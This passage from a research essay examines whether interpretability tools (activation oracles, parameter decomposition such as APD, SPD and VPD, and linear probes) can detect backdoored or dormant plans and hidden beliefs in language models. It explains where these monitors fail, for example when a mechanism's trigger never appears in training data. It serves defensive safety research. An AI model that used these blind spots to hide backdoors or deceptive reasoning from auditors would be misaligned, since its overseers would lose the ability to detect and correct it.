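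They also tested which training targets help. They argue that a reader can predict how web text continues mostly from the preceding text, without learning much about the model's thinking. Switching to text that the target model had generated raised their benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274. In a separate run, replacing LatentQA's questions with questions about a later part of the model's reasoning raised it to 0.310. This supports the idea that predicting further ahead helps, but the questions covered only reasoning that the model went on to write.

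Oracles can miss information even when it reaches the output. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognizes a test, but not to mention the test in its written reasoning. From activations just before the reasoning began, the best oracle readout predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of 0.632 across four benchmarks. The untrained base model's best readout reached 0.580. Donnelly and colleagues selected these readouts on the same benchmarks, so both figures are probably too high.

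### How a reader learns to ignore what is always there

Reading the raw activation doesn't remove the problem of training incentives. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained oracles on models that already had an unusual trait, such as a preference for Italian food. These oracles were much worse at detecting that trait than oracles trained on a neutral model, but they could still detect other traits.

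Their proposed explanation resembles the gradient argument for silent features. Write an activation as $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average over prompts and $\delta(x)$ depends on the prompt $x$. The training questions are about the prompt, so the correct answers depend on $\delta(x)$. An oracle that mentioned Italian food because of a component present in every activation would be wrong on every training example, so training teaches it to ignore that component.

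Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the same blind spot in models with a secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35 percent for those trained on a model hiding the same word. Probes could still detect the word inside the failing oracles. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely to appear in its answer, so the oracle had received the information but had learned not to report it.

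A developer could avoid this by training the oracle on a version of the model from before the trait appeared, but there may be no such version for traits that emerge during pretraining. Even an oracle trained on a clean model isn't always enough. Fornasiere and colleagues' neutral oracle detected the preference for Italian food from generic prompts, but no oracle recovered any of the hidden words from prompts unrelated to the secret-word game.

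## Does decomposing the weights avoid the loss?

Decomposing the weights preserves a dormant mechanism but doesn't ensure that anyone can find it. A network's weights are the same on every input, so they must contain the mechanism for a dormant plan even when the activations show no sign of the plan. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts that must add up to the original, so none of the mechanism is lost from the total. But the method learns how to group weights from their effects on the output. If a mechanism never affects the output on the training data, the method has no basis for making it a separate part.

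### The losses

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and learns a set of components, each a vector of the same length. Training combines three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
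- The minimality loss concerns single inputs. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the top few components as its weights, and penalizes any change in the output.
- The simplicity loss penalizes active components whose matrices have high rank. A matrix of rank one reads the activation along a single direction and writes along a single direction, while higher ranks combine several such steps.

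APD needs a lot of memory because every component takes as much as the whole network. Its results also depend heavily on how many components the researcher chooses to keep per input.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top .$$

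Given an activation $x$, subcomponent $c$ computes the number $V_c^\top x$ and writes that multiple of the direction $U_c$. A small auxiliary network predicts the subcomponent's causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays intact, while one with importance 0 must be removable, wholly or partly, without consequences. Leaving out a second version of the output term that alters one layer at a time, the loss is

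$$L = \lVert W - \textstyle\sum_c U_c V_c^\top \rVert^2 + \beta_1\, D(\text{output with random removals},\ \text{original output}) + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p ,$$

where $D$ measures the difference between outputs and the first term is averaged over the weights. The last term pushes every importance towards zero, so a subcomponent counts as needed only if the output suffers without it.

### From five features to a language model

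The clearest test uses the toy model of superposition described earlier, which stores five features in two dimensions. Each column of its weight matrix is the direction for one feature, so a correct decomposition has five parts, one per column. Standard matrix factorizations such as singular value decomposition can find at most two parts, because the matrix has rank two.

Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents. Five of them matched the five columns, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and 99.3 percent of the original length. The other 15 shrank to almost nothing. APD had also found the right directions, with a similarity of 0.998, but its parts had only 89 percent of the original length. The model used every column of the matrix on the training data, so this experiment doesn't show what happens to weights that the model never uses on that data.

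The largest model decomposed with this family of losses is a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), makes three changes that matter here. Besides removing unneeded subcomponents at random, it searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most. It adds a penalty that favors splitting a subcomponent with several jobs into several subcomponents. And it gives each matrix an explicit leftover, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents:

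$$\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top .$$

VPD fixes the leftover's importance at zero on every input, and another term keeps its squared size small. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71 on held-out text. Removing the leftover raises the loss to 2.72, and keeping only the subcomponents marked as needed for each token raises it to 2.94.

The "unneeded" label is not fully reliable, because removing some combinations of subcomponents with that label can change the output a great deal. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 40 after 320 steps.

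### Where a dormant mechanism can end up

The LessWrong explainer *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes two ways a subcomponent can be unused. The direction it reads may be absent from the activation, or what it writes may have no effect later in the network. In presenting APD, Braun and colleagues stated that learned components will ignore both kinds of direction. Yet the components must still add up to the original weights, including the unused ones.

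None of these papers plants a dormant mechanism in a model and looks for it afterwards. What follows is an inference from the losses.

Suppose a weight matrix contains a dormant mechanism $u v^\top$ that reads a trigger direction $v$, and that no training activation has any component along $v$. Removing the mechanism never changes an output on the training data, so neither random nor adversarial removals reveal it. The decomposition can assign it zero importance on every training input without increasing the loss. Only the term that compares the sum of the components with the original weights is sensitive to the mechanism, and several different decompositions satisfy that term.

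The mechanism could have an unneeded subcomponent to itself, but only by luck, because nothing in the loss favors that arrangement over a mixture. Take two dormant mechanisms, one that inserts vulnerabilities into code after a trigger and another that handles a rare programming language. Their sum can also be written as

$$u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top = \tfrac12 (u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2)^\top + \tfrac12 (u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2)^\top .$$

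Both sides have two rank-one parts and the same total. On the right, each part reads both triggers and writes both effects, so neither describes a mechanism the network has. Infinitely many such mixtures give the same total.

A dormant mechanism can also merge with one in use. If both write along the same direction $u$, then $u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u(v_1+v_2)^\top$, which is a single rank-one subcomponent. VPD's frequency penalty should prevent mergers between mechanisms that are both in use. For a subcomponent needed on $n$ tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$. For two mechanisms, each needed on a different 1,000 tokens, this expression totals 19,934 if they are separate and 21,933 if they are merged, so the penalty favors keeping them separate. If one of the two is never needed, the total is 9,967 either way, so the penalty doesn't discourage the merger.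 Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of merging in some VPD decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to have two unrelated functions.

Finally, the mechanism can stay in the leftover. In VPD, the size penalty discourages this, and nearly 29,000 unused subcomponents could absorb unused weights, so the mechanism seems more likely to end up in a mixture of unneeded subcomponents. In APD, the simplicity loss applies only to active components, so a component that is never active can be arbitrarily complicated and could hold every unused weight in the network.

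The papers discuss how a leftover of this sort could make a meaningless decomposition sum exactly to the original weights. The decomposition could have an unrelated component for every training input, each producing the right output by itself, plus one last component equal to whatever is missing from the total. Requiring that unneeded components be removable in any combination rules this out, because the unrelated components would disturb one another's outputs. But it doesn't rule out a leftover that contains a real dormant mechanism, since removing that mechanism changes nothing on the training data.

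Grouping the subcomponents afterwards doesn't help. VPD's clustering step merges subcomponents that tend to be needed on the same tokens, and dormant subcomponents are never needed, so the step has no basis for separating them. The LessWrong explainer compares the procedure to removing parts of a bicycle in every situation it encounters and grouping the parts that matter in the same situations. If none of those situations is a night ride, the lamp's wires are grouped with every other part that never mattered.

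### Rare is different from never

VPD handles rarely active mechanisms better than the L1-penalized dictionary did in the earlier calculation, where it dropped a plan whose trigger was rare. In VPD, the network that predicts importance takes activations from all layers and positions as input, so it can mark a mechanism as needed only on the tokens where that mechanism acts.

The benefit and the penalty both scale with how often the mechanism acts, so the frequency cancels, as it does for a dictionary whose encoder can read the trigger. The frequency penalty even favors rare mechanisms, because it adds $\log_2(1+n)$ per use, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the batch on which the mechanism is needed. That is about 10 for a mechanism needed on 1,000 tokens and 1 for a mechanism needed on one.

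A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announced VPD, raised a related worry that the method depends on circuits being rarely active and would struggle with those in constant use. The commenter guessed that circuits for a deceptive character trying not to get caught might be active on about one token in 10,000 in pretraining text, but much more often in later training if they were driving dangerous deception. According to the reply, several circuits in one layer would be hard to separate if all of them were active on every token, but anything less constant is much more manageable.

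In practice, this favorable result requires enough training examples to learn the mechanism, and the researchers must then notice it. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as in use if its average importance exceeds one in a million. A perfectly isolated mechanism that acts on one token in ten million would fall below that threshold and look unused.

### Silent beliefs on ordinary inputs

A model may compute a belief on every input but never act on it. Unlike the weights behind a dormant plan, the weights that compute this belief are active, but removing them doesn't change the output, so their importance should be zero. A monitor that reads only the list of needed subcomponents would therefore miss the belief, just as it could miss it when reading the code of an end-to-end SAE.

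VPD also provides a second measure, the subcomponent activation, which is $V_c^\top x$ scaled by the length of $U_c$. It records how strongly a subcomponent responds even if later layers cancel the effect. These activations preserve much more, because

$$Wx = \sum_c U_c\,(V_c^\top x) + \Delta x .$$

Any linear probe on the matrix's output $Wx$ can be rewritten as a linear probe on the subcomponent activations, apart from the leftover's contribution. A monitor could therefore still read the belief from these activations, but it would need labeled examples, and with those it could just as well probe $Wx$ directly.

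### What an auditor can do with the parts

When a dictionary's code has lost a distinction, the auditor has to go back to the activations. An auditor with a decomposition of the weights has all the relevant weights but doesn't know which ones to worry about. This is a better position because some checks don't require identifying the mechanism.

One option is to delete every part that the model didn't need for any training input. This would remove a dormant plan without anyone having to find it, unless the plan had merged with a part in use. It would also remove harmless abilities that the data didn't exercise, such as the rare programming language. Deleting VPD's leftover raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 on ordinary text, but nobody has tested whether such a deletion removes a hidden behavior.

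Another option is to run the model on live inputs with and without the parts that training never needed. A large difference in output would mean that weights nobody has examined are affecting the answer. Braun and colleagues mention a related possible application of APD, which is detecting when a network uses an unusual set of mechanisms. The comparison could let a monitor block a harmful answer before the user sees it, but it can't reveal the plan before the trigger arrives. There may also be considerable background noise, since keeping only the needed subcomponents raised VPD's loss by 0.23.

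An auditor can also choose different data. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a variant that takes less compute because it recovers only the mechanisms a model uses on a chosen set of inputs. If those inputs include the trigger, the dormant mechanism becomes active, and isolating it helps reduce the losses. But the auditor has to know or guess the trigger first.

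Some methods for decomposing weights don't guarantee that the parts they find include dormant weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes one such method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which reconstructs gradients of the output instead of the weights. A mechanism that has no effect on the output on the training data has a gradient of zero there, so this method could omit it, as a behavior-trained dictionary can.

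If the auditor has a copy of the model from before a suspect round of training, subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves only what that training changed, whether or not any input uses it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) applies this approach to fine-tuned models, with backdoors as its standard example. The LessWrong post *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports that, on three models trained to unlearn some content, the method detected use of that content with 36 to 95 percent accuracy and about 2 percent false alarms. The method breaks up the weight difference by singular value decomposition, so it can't separate mechanisms in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the weight difference instead. That would leave far fewer weights to search, but if the data lacked the trigger, nothing in VPD's training would push it to isolate the mechanism. The LessWrong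 post acknowledges the same limit. It could neither prove nor rule out a backdoor in the open models it examined, because its simulated traffic might not have contained the trigger.

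## Do models hold beliefs that never reach the output?

Researchers have found that several neural networks hold information that makes no difference to their outputs. There is much less evidence that language models often recognize a wrong answer without any sign of this in their output. The gap between what a probe detects and what the output shows often shrinks when researchers compare the probe with the model's output probabilities instead of its written answer.

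### Unstated, dormant and unused information

A feature dictionary trained on a model's outputs doesn't miss information just because the model uses it without stating it. For example, a model trained to conceal the user's gender still uses that information when it gives health advice.

Dormant information doesn't affect the output on ordinary inputs but would change it on others. A plan that the model acts on only after a trigger is dormant until then, and so is the user's gender while the model does arithmetic. A dictionary trained on the model's outputs keeps dormant information only if the training data contain enough of the inputs where it matters. Unused information doesn't affect the output on any input, so nothing in this training favors keeping it.

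Unused information can't cause a harmful output, but it may still help a monitor. If a language model represented that its answer was false but never acted on this, a monitor could use the representation to flag the answer. In the neutrino model, a property that made almost no difference to the direction estimate helped a second network predict the size of the error.

In practice, experiments rarely show whether information is dormant or unused, because nobody can test every input.

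### Information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing, the removal test described earlier, to check whether models use the information that probes can read from them. They found that a property can be easy for a probe to read without being important to the task, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues recount in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026).

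Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes can decode with what affects the prediction in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. The network treats each patch of an image as a token and uses one extra token to collect information for the final answer. In the last layers, a probe on a single patch containing a shape could read the whole image's count with more than 90 percent accuracy. But replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count didn't change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from these patches, yet replacing a patch's activation could flip the prediction from one to two.

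This model outputs the count, but the patches in its last layers also contain copies of it that no later computation uses. A behavior-trained dictionary that covered the whole layer could drop those copies and still keep the count.

A study of moral framing bears more directly on the worry about monitoring. Language models change their moral verdict on an event when the prompt describes it differently. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused*, found that a linear probe could already read the framing in the pretrained version of Gemma-3-4B, although the framing had no causal effect on that model's verdict. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that the framing lies nearly perpendicular to the direction that determines the verdict. Training a dictionary only to reproduce the pretrained model's verdicts would therefore not reward keeping the framing. A dictionary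 trained on ordinary text might still keep it, since the framing could affect other words there.

In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the framing did affect the verdict, and the framing's alignment with the judgment was 8.4 times as large. Later training can therefore make a model's output depend on information that the model previously didn't use. An audit that discarded the framing as irrelevant would have been out of date after the next round of training.

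Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively and studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. They used an SAE with 16,384 features to decompose the probe's direction. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing 16 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for random features.

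This is weaker evidence of silent information than it may seem. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18 percent of the answers, so the model does use what the probe reads. The alignment ranking also ignored how strongly each feature was active. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for this, the best 16 features for the probe flipped 17.6 percent. Some features may have seemed irrelevant to behavior only because they were inactive on most statements.

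In other cases, the readable direction does affect the output. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) found a direction that indicates whether a model judges an answer correct. Adding it to the activation shifted the verdict in all 14 combinations of model and dataset under two answer formats, and in 13 of 14 under a third. Information can also affect behavior when the available tools cannot read it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, a vector added to the activation steered the output even though three decoders had failed to read the answer.

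### How an intervention can activate a dormant direction

Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that a model normally uses the direction a researcher has changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the change can take effect through a dormant pathway instead. Their small linear example stores a number $x$ as an activation with three coordinates, and computes its output $y$ from the second and third:

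$$h = x\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad y = (0, 2, 1)\cdot h = x .$$

The first coordinate contains $x$, but the output does not depend on that coordinate. The second can affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

Suppose $x$ is 0 in one run and 1 in another. A researcher copies only the component along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from the second run into the first. The activation changes from $(0,0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, and the output rises from 0 to 1, just as it would if the researcher copied the entire activation. The edit works by using information in the first coordinate, which the network ignores, to switch on the second. The researcher might therefore wrongly conclude that the network uses $v$, even though $v$ doesn't include the third coordinate. Copying the first coordinate alone leaves the output at 0, correctly showing that the network doesn't use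 it.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a language model choosing between two names to complete a sentence. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, swapping one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while swapping that layer's entire activation didn't reduce it at all. They recommend always comparing the two. Swapping the entire activation shows what the network itself transmits at that location, whereas swapping a direction trained to have a large effect can change the output more.

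Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that such effects need not be illusions and may reveal real latent structure. For monitoring, the important question is whether an unusual input could activate the same pathway without any edit. If it could, information that looks unused is only dormant. Tanyel and Ayvaz do not answer this question.

### Why the written answer is the wrong comparison

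Many claims that models contain knowledge that their output doesn't show are based on comparing a probe's predictions with the model's text. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on hidden states with a few dozen labeled examples. These probes often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. The result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one reasoning model.

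Output probabilities can contain information that the written answer lacks. Suppose a model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 for two valid conclusions, and 0.90 and 0.80 for two invalid ones. It answers "yes" all four times, but the probabilities perfectly separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. By the earlier loss formula, a dictionary that reproduced the output perfectly could lose only information in the activation that these probabilities lack.

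Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found almost exactly this situation in the language model Qwen3-0.6B. They gave it logical premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit. The model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe, tested each time on a form of argument left out of its training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

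They then measured the output margin, which is the model's raw score for "YES" minus its score for "NO". The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is positive. Without any training, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887. It was positive in every case, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Subtracting one constant from it raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because the examples shifted the margins to center on zero.

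The comparison gives three possible diagnoses. If the margin ranks the cases well but the answers are poor, the model's threshold is badly placed. If a probe does much better than the margin, the model holds information that the margin doesn't reflect. If both do poorly, there is no evidence that the model has worked out the answer.

| Task | Model size | Written answers | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Gap, before rounding |
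|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.6 billion | always "YES" | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Logic | 4 billion | 93% correct | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Logic | 8 billion | 85% correct | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |
| Maze, 2–3 steps | 0.6 billion | always "YES" | 0.587 | 0.704 | 0.118 |
| Maze, 4–6 steps | 0.6 billion | always "YES" | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.043 |

On the logic task, most of the apparently hidden knowledge was already in the margin. The remaining gap was small in the larger models, though its 95 percent confidence interval stayed just above zero. This gap could still be useful to a monitor, since the probe correctly judged 63 percent of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model's lower accuracy came mostly from 113 replies that contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

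The maze task gives better evidence of a gap. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid and proposes a final position. Every wrong position is the endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. A probe given only the proposed position scored 0.500. On short paths, the probe on the full prompt reached 0.70, while the margin reached only 0.59. The model had evidently tracked part of the route without fully expressing the result in its choice between "YES" and "NO".

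Even the information behind this gap may still reach the output, because the margin is a single number and the probabilities of other tokens might reflect the missing verdict. In one variant of the logic task, the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. Its margin then had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse, and a classifier trained on the margin could recover the verdict by flipping the sign. For the maze, Villuri and colleagues didn't compare a probe on the hidden state with a probe on all the output probabilities, which would settle the question.

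### Larger gaps on multiple-choice tests

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported much larger gaps. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to fifty questions, then scored new answers along the resulting direction. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 48 to 80 percent on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 29 to 80 percent on TruthfulQA, a test in which confident answers are often wrong.

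A weak baseline may explain part of these gains. Armstrong and colleagues compared the direction with the average log probability of each answer's words, which depends on how common the wording is as well as whether the answer is true. They also used fifty labeled questions to find the direction, but none for the baseline.

Differences in wording may also contribute to the TruthfulQA result. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted to ARC-Challenge added only 5 to 13 percentage points on TruthfulQA, while one fitted to TruthfulQA itself added 38 to 45. Armstrong and colleagues took this as evidence that models represent different kinds of correctness separately. But the direction fitted to TruthfulQA might also reflect how that benchmark's right answers tend to be phrased.

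Their method didn't help when a model wrote its own answers. They generated five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose one. This gave 35.3 percent accuracy, compared with 36.0 percent for the model's default answer and 46.7 percent for a perfect choice among the five. They attributed the failure to the different format of the written answers.

The study of hidden factual knowledge described earlier, which found an average gap of 40 percent, is still the best evidence for a general gap. Villuri and colleagues found smaller gaps on logic problems, which weakens the study's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because they used different models and questions.

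### What else a probe could be reading

A probe that is more accurate than the model's output might be detecting something simpler than a hidden belief, so a claim of concealed knowledge needs controls for other explanations. One is that the probe relies on information in the visible text. In the usual experiment, models write their own answers and researchers train a probe to predict which ones are correct. For example, in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations at the words that contain the answer.

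Villuri and colleagues checked this kind of experiment by training a classifier on ten visible features of the answer text, such as its length and format. It scored 0.870 on new kinds of problems, compared with 0.856 for a probe on the hidden state. When they replaced keyword-based labels with verdicts from two language model judges, the classifier scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818, because the models mostly failed by writing fragments and incomplete conclusions. The keyword labels had also made the probes look better than they were, because those labels depended partly on the same surface details that hidden states encode.

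A probe can also score well using only information in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with features of the prompt, such as the category of the question. Hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the noise. In the logic experiment, a probe still scored 0.817 after Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so much of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. When the wrong conclusion only swapped who did what, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the premises clearly mattered in those cases.

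A fair comparison also requires training the output baseline on the same labels as the probe. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) did this for a probe that predicts when a model is vulnerable to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. A predictor fitted to the uncertainty of the output distribution scored 0.727. The probe scored 0.033 higher, but the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. The same probe led a weaker baseline, based on word frequencies, by 0.11, so reporting only that comparison would have made the probe's advantage look large.

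*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states add to a predictor that already combines several kinds of output information. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the output baseline was already close to the maximum and left little room for improvement. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, so the hidden states contained some information that the output-based predictor lacked.

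Finally, the information may concern the question and not the particular model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. On standard tests, the two kinds of probe did about equally well. Ashuach and colleagues suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. If so, the standard tests could hide a real advantage to using a model's own states.

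A model may also have no belief at all about whether its answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that a model's hidden state must encode its decision to refuse a question, because the model itself makes that decision. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. For one kind of false answer, the hidden states largely overlapped with those of true answers.

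### From small open models to frontier models

Silent information is probably common, but silent knowledge that an answer is wrong looks limited where researchers have used strong output baselines. Nobody has measured how often either occurs. Most comparisons with output probabilities test correctness, which is closely tied to what the prompt asks for. If a model can tell that a conclusion is invalid, its training has rewarded it for using that information in the answer. A belief about whether the conversation is a test may have no such connection to the answer. Moral framing in the pretrained Gemma model and event brightness in the neutrino model were also side information for their tasks. The small gaps for correctness therefore probably understate how much silent information models hold about other subjects.

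The evidence comes mostly from models far smaller than the best current ones. Neither Villuri and colleagues nor Armstrong and colleagues tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters. *Revealing economic facts* included a 70-billion-parameter model, but used the model's written answer as its comparison. Researchers outside the companies that build closed models can't run these tests on them, because a probe needs access to the model's activations.

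Frontier models might represent more than they express on problems at the edge of their ability. The largest gap that Villuri and colleagues found was on mazes that a very small model could only partly solve. The gains that Armstrong and colleagues reported on TruthfulQA didn't shrink with model size. They were 43 percentage points for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 52 for one with 8 billion. The gap in the logic experiment did shrink in larger models, which suggests that frontier models may express more of what they represent. But the logic task had become too easy to show a large gap, since the margin already scored 0.98 in the 4-billion-parameter model.

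Differences in training also make the extrapolation harder. The bias towards "YES" was already present in the pretrained 0.6-billion-parameter model, so training on human preferences didn't create it. In Gemma, instruction tuning connected the moral framing to the verdict. Neither result shows what happens when developers reward a model over a long period for outputs that look acceptable to people or automated monitors. Such training could connect more of the model's internal information to its output, or it could teach the model to keep some of that information out of its output.

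## Can a dormant plan be seen before it acts?

A dormant plan can sometimes be detected before it acts, but the best evidence comes from prompts that already contain the trigger. Linear probes have detected that a model was about to write vulnerable code before it wrote the first word. The same probes found nothing unusual on prompts without the trigger, and the activations may not have contained a plan for a dictionary to lose. If the activations do contain a plan, the training pressure on an output-trained dictionary to keep it depends on when the trigger comes.

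### Before, after or never

Suppose a coding assistant inserts a vulnerability when the user works for a certain company and asks for login code. One bit in the activations records whether the user works there, and the request for login code is the trigger.

If the request comes before the company's name, the encoder can read both facts at the same token. It may then learn a single feature for the combination, and that feature stays off when employees ask about anything else.

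If the company's name comes 200 tokens before the request, the encoder can't yet determine whether the bit will matter. End-to-end training can still reward keeping it, because this training replaces the original activations with decoded ones at every position and includes every position's output in the loss. If attention retrieves the bit from the early token when the request arrives, a dictionary that dropped the bit causes an error at the request.

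That reward disappears if the later position can recompute the bit. The layers below the dictionary still process the original text, so they may recompute the user's employer when the request arrives. The loss also stops at the end of each training passage, so training on short passages does not reward the dictionary for keeping a bit that matters only thousands of tokens later.

If nobody in the training data asks for login code, keeping the bit never lowers the output loss, so the dictionary keeps it only by chance, if at all.

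### Two histories with the same next token

Information that matters later but not now has an exact theory. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate it with a process that endlessly repeats three steps: emit a 0, emit a 1, emit a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point has to infer the current step from the tokens. The observer's belief $\eta$ is a list of three probabilities, one per step, and each new token $x$ changes it to

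$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}} .$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process at step $i$ emits $x$ and moves to step $j$. The symbol $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing $x$.

Suppose the observer has seen only "10". Either the 1 was fixed and the 0 was random, or the reverse, and the two explanations are equally likely. If the observer has seen "01" instead, both tokens must have been fixed, and a random bit comes next.

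| Tokens seen | Belief about the next step | Next token | Next two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | fixed 0 or fixed 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, 50% each | 01 (50%), 10 (25%), 11 (25%) |
| 01 | random bit, certain | 0 or 1, 50% each | 00 (50%), 10 (50%) |

The next token has the same odds in both rows, so a minimal code for the next token must merge the two histories. A code for the next two tokens has to separate them, because the second token from now is certainly 0 after "01" but is 0 only a quarter of the time after "10". Across all histories, there are seven possible beliefs but only five different next-token predictions, so a minimal code needs seven classes for the whole future and five for the next token.

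A transformer trained only on next-token prediction can still benefit from the finer distinction, because it will help predict a later token. To see whether transformers learn it, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about the process's hidden state, many of which give the same next-token odds. The researchers fitted a linear map from the trained model's activations to the correct beliefs. Distances between the beliefs recovered this way matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions, so the model had kept distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the next token.

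The map worked only on the activations of all layers together, because no single layer, including the last, represented the beliefs well. A dictionary usually covers one layer, so even perfect reconstruction there might preserve only part of such a belief. The processes in these experiments also had at most five hidden states and three kinds of token. Shai and colleagues expect a language model to compress its beliefs heavily, because natural language would require more dimensions than an activation has, but they don't know what the compression discards.

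### What models prepare for later tokens

A model might not compute a piece of information early, even if later tokens could benefit from it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why activations predict later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something useless for the current token because a later one will need it. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something for the current token that happens to help with later ones too. To tell these apart, they trained some models "myopically", so that errors on later tokens could not adjust the computation at earlier positions.

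One of their tasks resembles a rare trigger. Each position receives a random number $x$. The correct output is usually $x$, but with probability $p$ it is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten positions. At $p = 0.01$, about 90 percent of the sines are never used. The ordinary model still learned to compute them in advance and reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. A model can therefore learn to prepare early for a rare use, as long as that use occurs in training.

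Language models showed less evidence of deliberate preparation. Myopic training raised the loss of a small GPT-2 model only from 3.28 to 3.40, while preventing the model from using earlier positions at all raised it to 5.33. Most of the information used at later positions was already useful at the position where the model computed it. The increase in loss from myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size Wu and colleagues tried.

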